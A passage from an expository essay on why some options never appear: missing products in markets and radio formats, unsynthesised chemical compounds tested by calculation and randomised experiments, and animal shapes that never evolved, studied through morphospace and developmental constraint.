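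The average cost is now only partially identified, so the estimate is a range. A tighter limit on the differences would narrow the range, and a limit of zero would bring back the wrong answer of 4 million. Canay and colleagues admit that the data are little help in choosing the limit. Ho and Rosen see this trade-off throughout the field, with stronger assumptions making an answer more precise but less believable. Reporting a range lets readers see how much of the answer comes from the assumptions.

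The same kind of selection affects estimates of demand. Economists use changes in which products are available to study preferences. *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models* (2023) notes that recent theoretical work concentrates on changes unrelated to demand and does not examine the selection that firms' decisions create. If a firm launches recumbents only in cities where it has reason to expect keen riders, estimates based on sales there will overstate how keen riders are elsewhere.

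Eizenberg used his approach to ask whether new processors pushed basic computers off the market too quickly. He found that Intel's Pentium M chip crowded out laptops with the older Pentium III and Pentium 4. Keeping the older laptops on sale would not have raised total welfare, because the benefit to consumers would have roughly equaled the added fixed costs. But it would have given price-sensitive households better access to portable computers. The older laptops disappeared even though some of these households still wanted them.

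### Small groups of keen buyers

A product can also be missing because too few people want it, even if those people want it very much. Suppose a million people want a bicycle trailer for children, and 300,000 equally keen people want one for dogs. Each design has a fixed cost of 5 million euros, and the maker earns a margin of 10 euros on every trailer. The children's trailer would earn 10 million euros, more than its fixed cost, but the dog trailer would earn only 3 million, so nobody makes it.

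An observer who knows the fixed cost and the margin can conclude from the missing dog trailer that fewer than 500,000 people would buy one. There could be 300,000 keen buyers or none. If there are 300,000, the dog trailer would appear once the fixed cost fell below 3 million, without any change in what people want. Those 300,000 would choose the dog trailer at equal cost, so its absence does not show that they lack the preference.

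The dog trailer might be worth more to people than it costs. If the 300,000 buyers valued it, on average, at 8 euros more than its price, its total benefit would be 5.4 million. The maker would still collect only 3 million, unless it could charge more without losing too many customers.

Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, study groups like the dog owners, whose members share a taste that is less common in the market. They call such a group a *preference minority*. In their example, the majority has 1,000 people and the minority has 500, and each person uses only products aimed at their own group. The first such product attracts a quarter of the group, the second adds another eighth, the third a sixteenth, and so on. Each user pays 1, products aimed at the same group split the revenue equally, and each product has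 a fixed cost of 100.

| Products aimed at the group | Revenue per product, majority | Revenue per product, minority | Users added by the latest product, majority | Users added by the latest product, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 125 | 250 | 125 |
| 2 | 187.5 | 93.8 | 125 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 145.8 | 72.9 | 62.5 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 117.2 | 58.6 | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 48.4 | 15.6 | 7.8 |

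The two groups differ only in size. Firms enter as long as revenue per product exceeds 100, so the majority gets four products and the minority gets one. Someone who saw only the products might wrongly infer that members of the minority have simpler tastes or less interest.

Berry and colleagues point out that even a planner who cared equally about everyone would offer the minority fewer products, so the smaller number does not by itself show that the market is biased against the minority. The sign of bias is that the majority's fourth product adds only about 31 users, while a second product for the minority would add 62.5 at the same cost. A planner who kept the fourth product instead would have to care more about the majority.

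Berry and colleagues looked for this bias in American radio, where Waldfogel (2003), in *Preference Externalities*, had found that black and Hispanic people listen more in places where they make up a larger share of the population. They used data from 2005 on black and white listeners in 127 markets and on Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners in 83. As before, they estimated the fixed cost of a station by assuming that existing stations cover their costs and that one more station of the same type would not. The resulting upper and lower limits were within about 5% of each other on average, because adding a station to a market that already has many makes little difference to each station's revenue.

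The method works less well where a type of station is missing. Two markets had no station aimed at black listeners, and 11 had none aimed at Hispanic listeners. Without a station to provide an upper limit, the data gave only a minimum for the cost, so Berry and colleagues assumed that a minority station there would cost the same as a majority one. The assumption could hardly affect the overall results because it applied to so few markets, but a study of absent designs would depend on such assumptions throughout.

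Berry and colleagues then calculated how much weight a planner would have to give each group to choose the stations that the market produced. White listeners received two to three times the weight of black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners received one and a half to two times the weight of Hispanic listeners. These figures assume that advertisers pay about a third less to reach a minority listener, an estimate based on earlier research into station revenues. When the calculation assumed equal advertising rates, white listeners still received at least one and a half times the weight of black listeners, but there was little evidence of a difference between Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners.

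Advertising is another reason to be careful about inferring listeners' tastes from the stations on the air. Commercial stations earn their money from advertisers, so a station can be missing because advertisers place a low value on its audience. Black people listened more than others, with 10.9% tuned in during an average quarter of an hour, compared with 9.4% of everyone else.

Comparing cities can reveal some preferences that a missing option hides. A Hispanic listener in a city with no Spanish-language station may tune in to an English-language one, and someone who saw only that city might think that Hispanic people prefer English. Across the 83 markets, however, Spanish-language stations attract 53% of Hispanic listening. Berry and colleagues use the size of each group as an instrument, since a larger group attracts more stations. This method assumes that people in large and small communities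 have similar tastes.

The comparison also works only if the group's share of the population varies from place to place. Berry and colleagues note that this share often varies little for groups defined by age, and even less for those defined by gender. If a group is too small in every market to cover a product's fixed cost, nobody will sell the product anywhere, so comparing sales between cities can't show that the group wants it.

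## Can calculation and experiment separate the impossible from the untried?

Someone who studies markets can learn little about a product that nobody has ever sold, but chemists can test whether a missing compound is possible. They can calculate whether it would hold together without knowing what anybody wants, and then try to make it. Both methods give evidence that doesn't depend on what earlier makers chose.

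### Four hundred missing compounds

Gautier, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds*, studied a family of compounds that combine three elements in equal proportions (ABX) and have 18 outer electrons for every three atoms. Chemists had reported only 83 of the 483 possible members. The team calculated that 54 of the other 400 should be stable, and grew 15 of these in the laboratory. All 15 had the predicted crystal structure.

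Their stability test has two steps. The first is to find the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. They compared 41 known types of crystal structure and, for a few compounds, also searched from random starting arrangements. They then checked that the atoms' vibrations would not pull the lowest-energy structure apart. The second step is to compare that structure's energy with the energy of every mixture of known substances that the same atoms could form. Equal parts of calcium, nickel and oxygen have less energy as calcium oxide and nickel metal than as CaNiO, so CaNiO should not form.

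The lowest energies that the competing substances can reach form a surface called the *convex hull*. Suppose the lowest-energy competing mixture is at −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A compound at −0.60 eV lies 0.10 eV below the hull and should be stable, while one at −0.45 eV lies 0.05 eV above it and should tend to decompose.

Gautier and colleagues checked the method on 44 known compounds, and it was right about all of them. They also tried to make nine compounds that it had marked as unstable, and none formed. Scandium, rhodium and tellurium combined as predicted, although nobody had reported any compound from that branch of the family. The method also correctly predicted that scandium, iridium and tellurium would not combine.

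These failures test the claim that some gaps exist for a physical reason. But there were only nine, and even if they were a random sample, up to 28% of the compounds marked unstable could still be made with the same methods (at 95% confidence). The team also used only two techniques, melting the elements with an electric arc and heating them in sealed tubes.

The calculation offers a physical reason for most of the 400 gaps, but it doesn't explain why chemists had not made the 54 stable compounds. Cost may be one reason, since 14 of the 15 that Gautier and colleagues grew contain iridium, rhodium, palladium or platinum, which are all expensive. This is weak evidence, though, because two-thirds of the whole family contain one of those metals. Toxicity may be another reason. Eleven of the 54 contain arsenic, and those gaps stayed open partly because the ingredients are poisonous to people,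 which is why the team left arsenides alone.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2012) had earlier asked, in *Sorting Stable versus Unstable Hypothetical Compounds*, whether the missing members of a related family were unstable or nobody had tried to make them. Of 488 unreported compounds, they calculated that 235 were stable and 235 unstable, with 18 too close to call. The stable share was 48%, compared with about 14% in the 18-electron family, so an observer can't assume that physics explains the same share of gaps everywhere. Chemists had already made five of the 235 stable compounds, but the two main databases had left them out.

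### What the stability test leaves out

The test can make a compound look too stable if researchers overlook a competing substance, or not stable enough if they overlook the compound's most stable structure. The calculations also apply at absolute zero, while chemists usually make these compounds in a furnace.

An unstable compound, one that lies above the hull, may not be impossible either. Diamond has slightly more energy than graphite under ordinary conditions, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that most experimentally known materials lie fairly near the hull, but that some lie far above it.

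A chemist also can't learn how to make a compound from its position below the hull. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) points out that success depends on the starting materials and the reaction conditions. Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, give the example of Sr₂FeMoO₆, an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. When chemists heat the usual three ingredients together, strontium and molybdenum quickly form a by-product. This step uses up 93% of the energy that drives the whole reaction, so the rest goes slowly and the result is impure. One group combined the strontium and iron first, which kept 75% of the energy for the final step, and got the pure compound after two hours of final heating. A chemist who knew only the usual route could have concluded that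 the pure compound could not be made.

Narayan, Rubeck and colleagues (2015), in *Computational and experimental investigation for new transition metal selenides and sulfides*, show how hard it is to interpret a failed synthesis. They chose 27 combinations of elements for which the main database listed no three-element compound, and calculated that 24 candidate compounds would lie on or near the hull. None of the candidates they tried to synthesize formed. They offer three explanations: the combinations may have no three-element compounds, other compounds may exist that their method did not consider, or their laboratory techniques may have been unsuitable.

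Their own figures suggest that the failure is weak evidence. To avoid missing real compounds, they accepted candidates up to 0.1 eV above the hull, and estimated that only 5% to 10% of such candidates would be real. At those rates, if they tried 15, the chance that all would fail was between 21% and 46%. The calculation was also less accurate for these elements. Only 40% of 106 known compounds of the same kind lay on the calculated hull, so under a strict test most of them would have counted as unstable.

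Narayan and colleagues skipped several candidates containing scandium or copper because they expected them to have no interesting magnetic properties. Someone who looked only at the database would see those gaps among the others and could not tell that the chemists' interests had helped keep them open.

### Newer tests of predicted compounds

Public databases now each list roughly 100,000 predicted stable compounds. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that at least one of three databases placed on or near the hull. Eight formed, six in a predicted structure and two in another arrangement of the same atoms. Chemists had already reported three of the eight, and only three were wholly new compounds with the predicted order.

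Ten of the others probably formed a disordered version, in which two elements share the same positions at random instead of each having its own. High temperatures favour disorder, but the databases' calculations leave out temperature. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 lay below the hull in one and above it in another.

Other recent tests have used looser definitions of success. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Critics re-examined its data and concluded that none was new, since most looked like disordered versions of known materials. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a correction now lists 36 successes and four inconclusive results, and describes the materials only as new to the laboratory's own prediction system. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*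 (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports making 7 of 16 targets in three days.

| Test | Compounds tried | Compounds formed | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | Only unreported compounds with the predicted order |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | No successes to classify |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | Partly disordered versions, and compounds already known elsewhere |
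| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | Six compounds that others had already reported |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Three compounds that others had already reported |

The success of Gautier and colleagues therefore looks exceptional. Their six purest products lay at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiments. They also worked in a family that chemists understand well. The calculation seems to be a good guide for compounds far from the hull but a poor one for those close to it.

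Di Gianluca and colleagues found that a few extra checks would have helped predict which of their 34 targets formed. Eleven targets lay below the hull in one database, had a low predicted chance of disorder, and had structures that vibrations would not break up. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the team chose these checks after seeing the results, so the checks need to be tested on new compounds.

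A structure's familiarity may also affect whether it can be made. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) finds that the targets the A-Lab made were closer than the inconclusive targets to the kinds of structure chemists had found before. Unfamiliar structures may be harder to make, or chemists may have worked out good recipes only for familiar ones. The paper treats the result as a consistency check, and the result cannot distinguish between these explanations.

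### An experiment on unpopular ingredients

Calculation can suggest that an option is physically possible. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) ran reactions under randomly chosen conditions to find out whether chemists had avoided options that work, and reported the results in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. They studied crystals that grow when a metal oxide forms around an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic molecule that acts as a template. Journals require chemists to deposit such structures in the Cambridge Structural Database, which held 5,010 of them, made with 415 amines. Just 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the structures.

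Chemists might have had a good reason to prefer those amines. Jia and colleagues tried to rule out four kinds of reason unrelated to human habits or psychology.

They dismissed technical difficulty as an explanation because chemists have used the method, heating the ingredients in water in a sealed vessel, for over 50 years, and neither the popular nor the unpopular choices put unusual demands on the equipment. They also dismissed the intended use of the crystals, arguing that varied structures have varied uses, so chemists should want as many different amines as possible. This argument is the weakest of the four because it assumes what chemists want, and individual chemists may have wanted a publishable crystal more than a varied database.

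To examine availability and cost, they chose 55 amines that anyone could buy in 5-gram quantities. Of these, 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database's structures. Prices did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the prices came from one supplier's website in November 2018, while the structures had accumulated over decades. An amine that is cheap now may have been expensive when chemists settled on their favourites.

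The remaining possibility was that popular amines form crystals more readily. To test this, Jia and colleagues planned ten reactions for each amine and carried out 548 in total. Every reaction used the same amounts of vanadium and boron compounds and ran for 24 hours at 90 °C. A computer chose the acidity and the amount of amine at random from ranges centred on literature values, excluding physically unreasonable ones. The students who ran the reactions and scored the results did not know which amines were popular. A reaction counted as a success only if it produced single crystals large enough to determine their structure by the standard method.

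At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). If popularity made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the less popular amines about 26% of the time. Jia and colleagues concluded that the only remaining explanation for the skewed choices was a human one.

### How much the experiment establishes

With so few amines, the result doesn't show that the two groups are equally good. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a 36-point disadvantage for popular amines to a 12-point advantage. But even a 12-point advantage would be far too small to explain directly why the amines in the top 17% appear in an average of 56 structures each in the database, and the rest in an average of 3. Something would have had to amplify the advantage, such as chemists copying one another's successes.

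Twelve of the 28 less popular amines were absent from the database, and only seven of the 28 failed completely. Even if all seven were among the absent ones, at least five absent amines must have produced good crystals. Physical impossibility therefore does not explain why those amines were missing.

Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. Ten of the 27 popular amines also failed in every random reaction, although the database shows that chemists have grown crystals with them, perhaps using other metals. Ten failed attempts with an amine therefore don't prove that it can't form crystals. An amine that works under 5% of the conditions in the range will fail in all ten random attempts about 60% of the time.

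The experiment also covered only vanadium borates, while the database includes oxides of many metals. Every amine tested was for sale, so we can infer little from the results about amines that nobody stocks, which may be missing because they are expensive or unstable. Suppliers presumably stock what chemists ask for, so the amines on sale may already reflect earlier habits.

Jia and colleagues decline to say which human cause was at work. They suggest, for example, that chemists might choose symmetrical molecules because they find them attractive or because they remember them more easily. Either reason would skew the database in the same way. The first would be a preference, and the second is closer to convention, because chemists would be repeating what they had seen others use. Researchers would have to experiment on the chemists to separate the two, for example by showing them equally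 successful amines and recording which they picked.

Schrier and Norquist, who co-wrote the paper, later called chemists "creatures of habit" in *Rolling the dice again*. This reading is plausible and fits their laboratory's old notebooks. In 557 earlier vanadium borate reactions, students had almost always set the pH to 8, the value in the first published report. The random reactions worked over a wide range of pH, although higher values did better. But the notebooks don't show why the students kept to pH 8, since a student who feared failure would have made the same choices as one who never thought of changing the recipe.

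### Models trained on habit and on chance

Jia and colleagues also tested whether the skewed choices would make a computer model worse at predicting which reactions succeed. They trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random reactions, using the same 37 amines in both. They then tested the models on 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines. The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the best model trained on random reactions.

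The two models disagreed about 23 of the 110 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, and it was wrong about 16 of them. Overall, it correctly predicted 46% of the successful reactions, compared with 85% for the other model. It predicted no successes for two of the seven amines that could form crystals. A chemist who relied on it would not have made those two crystals, and they would have stayed missing because earlier chemists had rarely tried such reactions.

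These results are less certain than the headline figures suggest. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. A score of 69% is also poor, since a model that always predicted failure would have scored 63%. The advantage of random data depended on the type of model. Of the seven types Jia and colleagues tried, four did better with random data and three with human choices. When both models predicted each outcome from the two most similar past reactions, the scores were 71% and 69%. The test reactions were also random, which favoured the model trained on random data.

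Jia and colleagues then ran 100 more reactions that one model expected to succeed and the other expected to fail, and the results were again mixed. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other didn't. The model trained on human choices was right in 16 of 20 cases, slightly better than the 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other didn't. It was right in 26 of 60 cases, with at least one success for every amine. Training on human choices therefore seems to have made the model too pessimistic about unfamiliar conditions without making its predictions of success less accurate.

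### Habits in published recipes

Sun and David describe similar patterns in a much larger body of chemistry. Between 2016 and 2019, Sun helped extract 31,782 recipes for reactions between solids and 35,675 for reactions in solution from published papers. The recipes cluster heavily. In the solution data, 7% of the combinations of elements account for 80% of the recipes.

Many gaps in these data exist only because the record is incomplete. Chemists know of oxides for 785 pairs of metals, and the collection has recipes for 58% of those pairs. The figure is 13% for sulfides and 6% for nitrides. One reason is that the software covered only papers published after 2000, and chemists had done much of the work on nitrides before then. The missing recipes are therefore not good evidence that nitrides are hard to make.

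Other gaps seem to come from chemists' habits. About 80% of the recipes for a well-known family of superconductors containing yttrium, barium and copper use barium carbonate as the barium source. The reaction often takes many hours, and chemists have to stop to regrind the powder and heat it again. Sun and his collaborators made one of these superconductors in 25 minutes by using barium peroxide instead. Sun and David say the faster recipe is rare because chemists habitually follow published ones. They add that once a recipe works, the chemists who developed it usually move on to study the material and seldom improve the method.

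But barium peroxide is also difficult to weigh out accurately, because it reacts slowly with air and about 5% of it turns into carbonate over time. That is a small cost in the sense used here, and chemists who put accuracy before speed might reasonably avoid the compound. The recipes alone can't show how much of the gap is due to habit and how much to this inconvenience.

Sun and David argue that models trained on such recipes mostly learn how chemists think. A model may predict a heating time of 24 hours because people leave furnaces on overnight. They consider the rare recipes more useful, because a complicated method suggests that the simple one failed. The unusual route to Sr₂FeMoO₆ led Sun and his collaborators to the general idea that chemists should avoid starting materials whose first reaction uses up most of the available energy.

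A robotic laboratory tested the idea by making 35 known oxides both from the usual ingredients and from ones chosen to keep energy available for the last step. The unusual ingredients often worked better, and some of them were in none of the collected recipes. Their absence from the collection was therefore not evidence against them.

A targeted search like this needs a theory of where good options might be hidden, while a random one needs only a list of options and a range for each. Jia and colleagues recommend drawing at random after removing whatever is impossible, unsafe or too expensive. This stops chemists' preferences from influencing which of the remaining options they try, and gives each one some chance of selection. But researchers will never try an option they wrongly removed as impossible. Schrier and Norquist claim only that random choice is better than relying on people, not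 that it is the best way to explore.

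## How do biologists explain shapes that never evolved?

Most of the animal shapes that people can describe have never existed. No designer rejected them, so biologists who study the missing shapes don't have to consider human prices, rules or tastes, but they still struggle to tell one explanation from another. Coiled shells are the classic example, because they fossilise well and a few numbers can describe their shape.

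### Raup's space of shells

A snail enlarges its shell by adding material at the opening, which produces a spiral that widens by about the same factor with every turn. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup used this regularity to describe the general form of coiled shells with four numbers:

- W is the factor by which the shell's radius grows in one turn.
- D is the distance from the axis of the coil to the inner edge of the opening, divided by the distance to the outer edge.
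- T measures how far the coil moves along its axis as it turns, which makes the difference between a tall shell and a flat one.
- S is the width of the opening divided by its height.

Tamborini (2026) reports in *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* that Raup assumed these numbers could vary independently. According to Solé in *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*, if evolution had explored the space freely for millions of years, shells should fill it more or less evenly. But when Raup plotted ammonoids, extinct squid relatives whose shells mostly coil flat, he found that their values of W and D fell in a rough triangle, leaving most of the space empty.

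Most ammonoids lie on the side of the curve W = 1/D where successive turns of the shell touch. Suppose D is 0.4 and the outer edge of the opening is 20 mm from the axis, so the inner edge is at 8 mm. If W is 2, the previous turn reached 10 mm from the axis, so the two turns overlap. If W is 3, it reached only 6.7 mm, which leaves a gap.

McGhee (2010), in *Evolutionary constraint in theoretical morphospace*, stresses that such emptiness is an empirical finding and asks what could cause it. A missing form may be impossible for any animal to grow, possible to grow but not to survive with, or workable but not yet evolved. McGhee notes that biologists have confused matters by giving limits on growth at least six names, including "developmental", "architectural" and "fabricational". Three kinds of test help to separate these explanations.

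### How would the missing shells perform?

Researchers can measure how well a shell works even if no animal ever grew it. In the 1970s Chamberlain measured the drag on plexiglass shell models and found that it rises with both W and D. Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, also calculated the interior space each shape provides for a given amount of shell material. Performance on both measures starts to drop sharply once the turns stop touching, so poor function could explain why ammonoids rarely have open coils.

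The explanation can't be that molluscs in general are unable to grow such shells. The probable ancestors of ammonoids had shells beyond the curve, and some later ammonoids evolved open shells again.

If a missing shell would do as well as existing ones at everything that matters to the animal, poor performance can't explain its absence. Finding that it would perform badly is less informative, because the shell may also be impossible to grow. Researchers also have to know which tasks matter. If they measured only drag, they would struggle to explain why many ammonoids had high-drag shells.

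Tendler and colleagues explain missing shapes by assuming that animals face several tasks and that no shape is best at all of them. Suppose there are three tasks, and performance at each falls steadily with distance from the best shape for it. The three best shapes form the corners of a triangle. For any shape outside the triangle, some shape on the triangle's edge is closer to all three corners and therefore better at every task. Natural selection should then keep animals inside the triangle, at a position that depends on how much each task matters where they live.

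The theory lets a biologist work backwards from the corners to the tasks. Tendler and colleagues fitted a triangle to the ammonoids' shell shapes and looked for a task that the shell at each corner might perform best.

| Suggested task | Corner of the fitted triangle | Calculated best shape |
|---|---|---|
| Most interior space for the shell material | D = 0.69, W = 1.35 | D = 0.67, W = 1 |
| Least drag | D = 0.003, W = 1.04 | D = 0, W = 1 |
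| Fastest growth in diameter | D = 0.004, W = 4.59 | D = 0.12, W = 4.44 |

The matches are fairly close, and the three tasks together predict a slightly curved triangle much like the real one. But Tendler and colleagues chose the tasks after seeing the corners. They say shells near the third corner might instead have helped with swimming or keeping the animal the right way up. The results show that function could account for the empty region, but they support that explanation less strongly than a prediction made in advance would.

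### Do the same regions refill after extinctions?

Mass extinctions killed off most ammonoids several times. If some shell shapes were missing because of which lineages happened to arise, the survivors' descendants should have evolved a different range of shapes each time.

Tendler and colleagues checked this with data on 990 genera (groups of closely related species). They compared genera from three periods bounded by extinctions: 113 from 372 to 359 million years ago, 386 from 359 to 252 million years ago, and 392 from after 252 million years ago. In each period, a triangle fitted the data better than it fitted scrambled versions of the same data.

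The three triangles were also similar. For each pair, Tendler and colleagues divided the area the two triangles share by the total area they cover, and got 0.84, 0.74 and 0.71. Even at 0.71, two triangles of equal size would share about 83% of their area. Fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of randomly drawn triangles overlapped as much.

That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. The survivors started inside the old triangle, so their descendants would probably have overlapped with it more than a random triangle does, even if their shapes had changed at random. The better evidence is that ammonoids survived for almost 190 million years after the last of these extinctions and still mostly filled the same region. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for the gaps around it.

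The refilling was also incomplete. With S included, the data form a pyramid with five corners, and after the extinction 252 million years ago ammonoids were largely absent from one corner, where shells are rounded and have wide openings. Tendler and colleagues suggest that the tasks those shells served had become less important. Earlier ammonoids had grown such shells, so the survivors may instead have lost the ability to grow them.

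Refilling can't distinguish limits on function from limits on growth. The survivors all inherited much the same way of building a shell, so they would also refill the same region if it contained the only shapes they could grow.

### What can malformed animals reveal?

The biologist Pere Alberch looked to malformed animals for evidence of which forms can grow, whether or not they could survive in the wild. If a form appears among malformed animals but in no species, his reasoning suggests that selection explains its absence. If it doesn't appear even among malformed animals, development probably can't produce it. For example, two-headed vertebrates are fairly common among malformations, while three-headed ones seem not to occur.

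A form may still be missing because it is rare. Suppose a body axis splits to give two heads once in 100,000 births, and a second split is just as rare and independent of the first. Three heads would then appear once in 10 billion births, so biologists could easily never see a case even though development permits it.

*The Logic of Monsters* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) describes experiments in which Alberch and Emily Gale caused malformations themselves instead of relying on rare accidents. They treated the developing left feet of frogs and axolotls (a kind of salamander) for 25 minutes with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing, and used the untreated right feet for comparison. About a third of the treated animals lost a whole toe. The frogs lost the first toe much more often than any other, while the axolotls lost only the fifth.

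Wild species show the same pattern. Frogs that have lost toes in evolution tend to lack the first toe, while salamanders tend to lack the fifth or fourth. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024), in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, explain that toes form in a different order in the two groups, and that the last toe to form is the first to disappear when there are too few cells. Selection may still have favoured smaller feet, but the order of development would determine which toe was lost.

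Galis and colleagues object that toes disappear in evolution because the body destroys a toe that has begun to form, and that vertebrates usually keep five because the genes involved have other functions. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that this addresses why animals keep five toes, whereas Alberch asked why frogs and salamanders lose different ones. The reply seems right, though an experiment on two species with one drug can't show how often development determines which toes are lost.

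Breeding experiments can also show that a form is possible. Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, discusses researchers who bred butterflies for larger front eyespots and smaller rear ones on the forewing, and for the reverse. Both attempts succeeded, so if such wings are missing in the wild, it isn't because butterflies can't grow them.

The absence of a malformation is harder to interpret because selection also acts inside the egg or womb. According to *The logic of monsters* (Cao, Garai and colleagues, 2024), historical records include only malformed animals that lived long enough for somebody to notice them. A three-headed embryo that died after a few days would have left no record, and biologists would wrongly conclude that development can't produce one.

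Cao and colleagues propose looking earlier in development, at clusters of stem cells that organise themselves into embryo-like structures in a dish. Some of these form the beginnings of a spine and spinal cord without the rod of tissue that normally guides them. Researchers can grow the clusters in large numbers and see where each one fails. The simpler types form successfully 70% to 95% of the time, but the most complex usually do so only 0.1% to 2% of the time. Selection still affects the results, because it shaped the animals that the stem cells come from.

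### What would unbiased production look like?

In 1985 Alberch and several other biologists defined a *developmental constraint* as a bias or limit that the developmental system imposes on the production of new forms. But a bias is a departure from some expectation. A die is biased if it lands on six more than a sixth of the time, and it is unclear what the corresponding expectation would be for animals. The same difficulty arose for bicycles, in estimating how often makers would combine an unusual frame with an unusual drive.

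Salazar-Ciudad argues that biologists have tacitly expected variation to be equally likely in every direction, and that nothing supports this. Bodies take shape only because cells divide, move and signal to one another, so variation in form doesn't exist until development produces it. In one of his simulations, a sheet of cells folds in response to a chemical signal from one edge. Small mutations could change only how strongly the sheet curved and how quickly the curvature faded with distance from the edge. He thinks it makes no sense to ask why the sheet doesn't take one of infinitely many other shapes unless there is some reason to expect that shape.

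Even a simple measure of how much of the range of possible shapes is empty depends on which shapes biologists count as possible. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) compared the outlines of 944 living specimens, from bacteria to trees, with 15,389 artificial shapes. The living forms filled about 0.04% of the space that the artificial ones covered. But Dera and colleagues made the artificial shapes with a formula and drawing software, and they acknowledge that other methods could extend the space, so the percentage depends partly on how they made the shapes.

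Alberch and Gale's experiment partly avoids the objection because it compares two kinds of animal. Frogs and axolotls lost different toes after the same treatment, which shows that they develop differently. That conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about how toes would vary without developmental bias. Cao and colleagues accept comparisons of this kind, but they say no experiment could reveal what variation would look like without development.

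Salazar-Ciudad's own answer is to base expectations on how bodies grow. He thinks Raup did this, because Raup started from how shells grow and then asked why some of the resulting forms are missing. This makes the gaps Raup found more meaningful than gaps in an arbitrary space. But Raup's model describes the geometry of growth, not the cells that carry it out, so its equations may permit shells that no mollusc could make.

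For some molecules, researchers can calculate how often each shape should appear by chance. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds into a shape, and mutations affect the shape only by changing the chain. If nine out of ten possible chains fold into shape A and the rest fold into shape B, random chains will form A 90% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if both shapes were equally likely.

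Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, compared these two expectations with nature. For chains of 55 units, they estimated that about 10 million broad types of shape are possible. A database of natural RNA contained only 63 of them. When they folded 5 million random chains on a computer, they got 183 types, including all 63 from the database. Types that were more common among the random chains also tended to be more common in nature, with a correlation of 0.93.

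This is strong evidence that most of the missing RNA shapes are absent because mutation rarely produces them. Selection may still determine the finer details that the broad types leave out. The missing shapes are possible and might be useful, so they belong with the forms that have not yet arisen, although evolution might never produce them by chance.

A form can also be missing because mutation rarely produces it, even if it would do better than the existing ones. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, studied biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from a few numerical "genes". Some figures were many orders of magnitude more likely than others to arise by mutation. In simulations, a moderately successful figure that arose often could beat a better one that arose rarely. A biologist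 who saw only the winner might wrongly conclude that the missing figure was inferior.

Knowing all the growth rules may still not be enough to explain why some shapes never evolved. In *Morphological Evolution*, Aaron, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues (2022) evolved simulated robots whose bodies grow by adding segments, with a rule that lengthens a branch before starting a new one. Selection on the traits they measured explained only part of the differences in the robots' success. They also compared the populations with random walks through the space of body shapes. A walk with a built-in bias resembled the early generations but not the later ones, so the influence of development seemed to change as the robots evolved.

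### Counterparts for human designs

Performance tests apply most directly to designed objects. Engineers can calculate the drag or strength of a bicycle that nobody has built, much as Chamberlain measured shells that no animal had grown. Architects have also borrowed Raup's idea of a space of possible shapes. Tamborini describes how Achim Menges mapped the possible joints between wooden panels and marked those that a particular robotic workshop could make. The unmarked joints are not physically impossible, since a workshop with other tools might be able to make them.

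The hard part is deciding what a design should be good at. Shells are ultimately measured by survival and reproduction, so biologists can look for tasks that contribute to them. A bicycle's tasks include comfort and looks, so an engineer must know something about what riders want before claiming that a missing bicycle would perform badly. Rules can also limit the range of existing designs in ways that no measure of performance explains, as the UCI's limit on the position of the crank did.

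The return of recumbents in the 1970s resembles ammonoids refilling their triangle, but it is weaker evidence because builders could read about Mochet's machines or find an old one in a shed, whereas surviving ammonoids could not copy extinct shells. A closer counterpart would be two groups of makers who arrived at the same designs without knowing of each other. The groups would also need different tools and training. Otherwise, they might agree only because of shared limits, as the surviving ammonoids may have done.

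Prototypes and failed products correspond to Alberch's malformed animals. A two-headed calf shows that development can produce two heads, so selection is the likely reason no two-headed species evolved. Similarly, a working prototype that never reaches the shops shows that physics isn't the obstacle. But the obstacle could still be cost, a rule, the human body or buyers' tastes, and Alberch's method can't distinguish among them.

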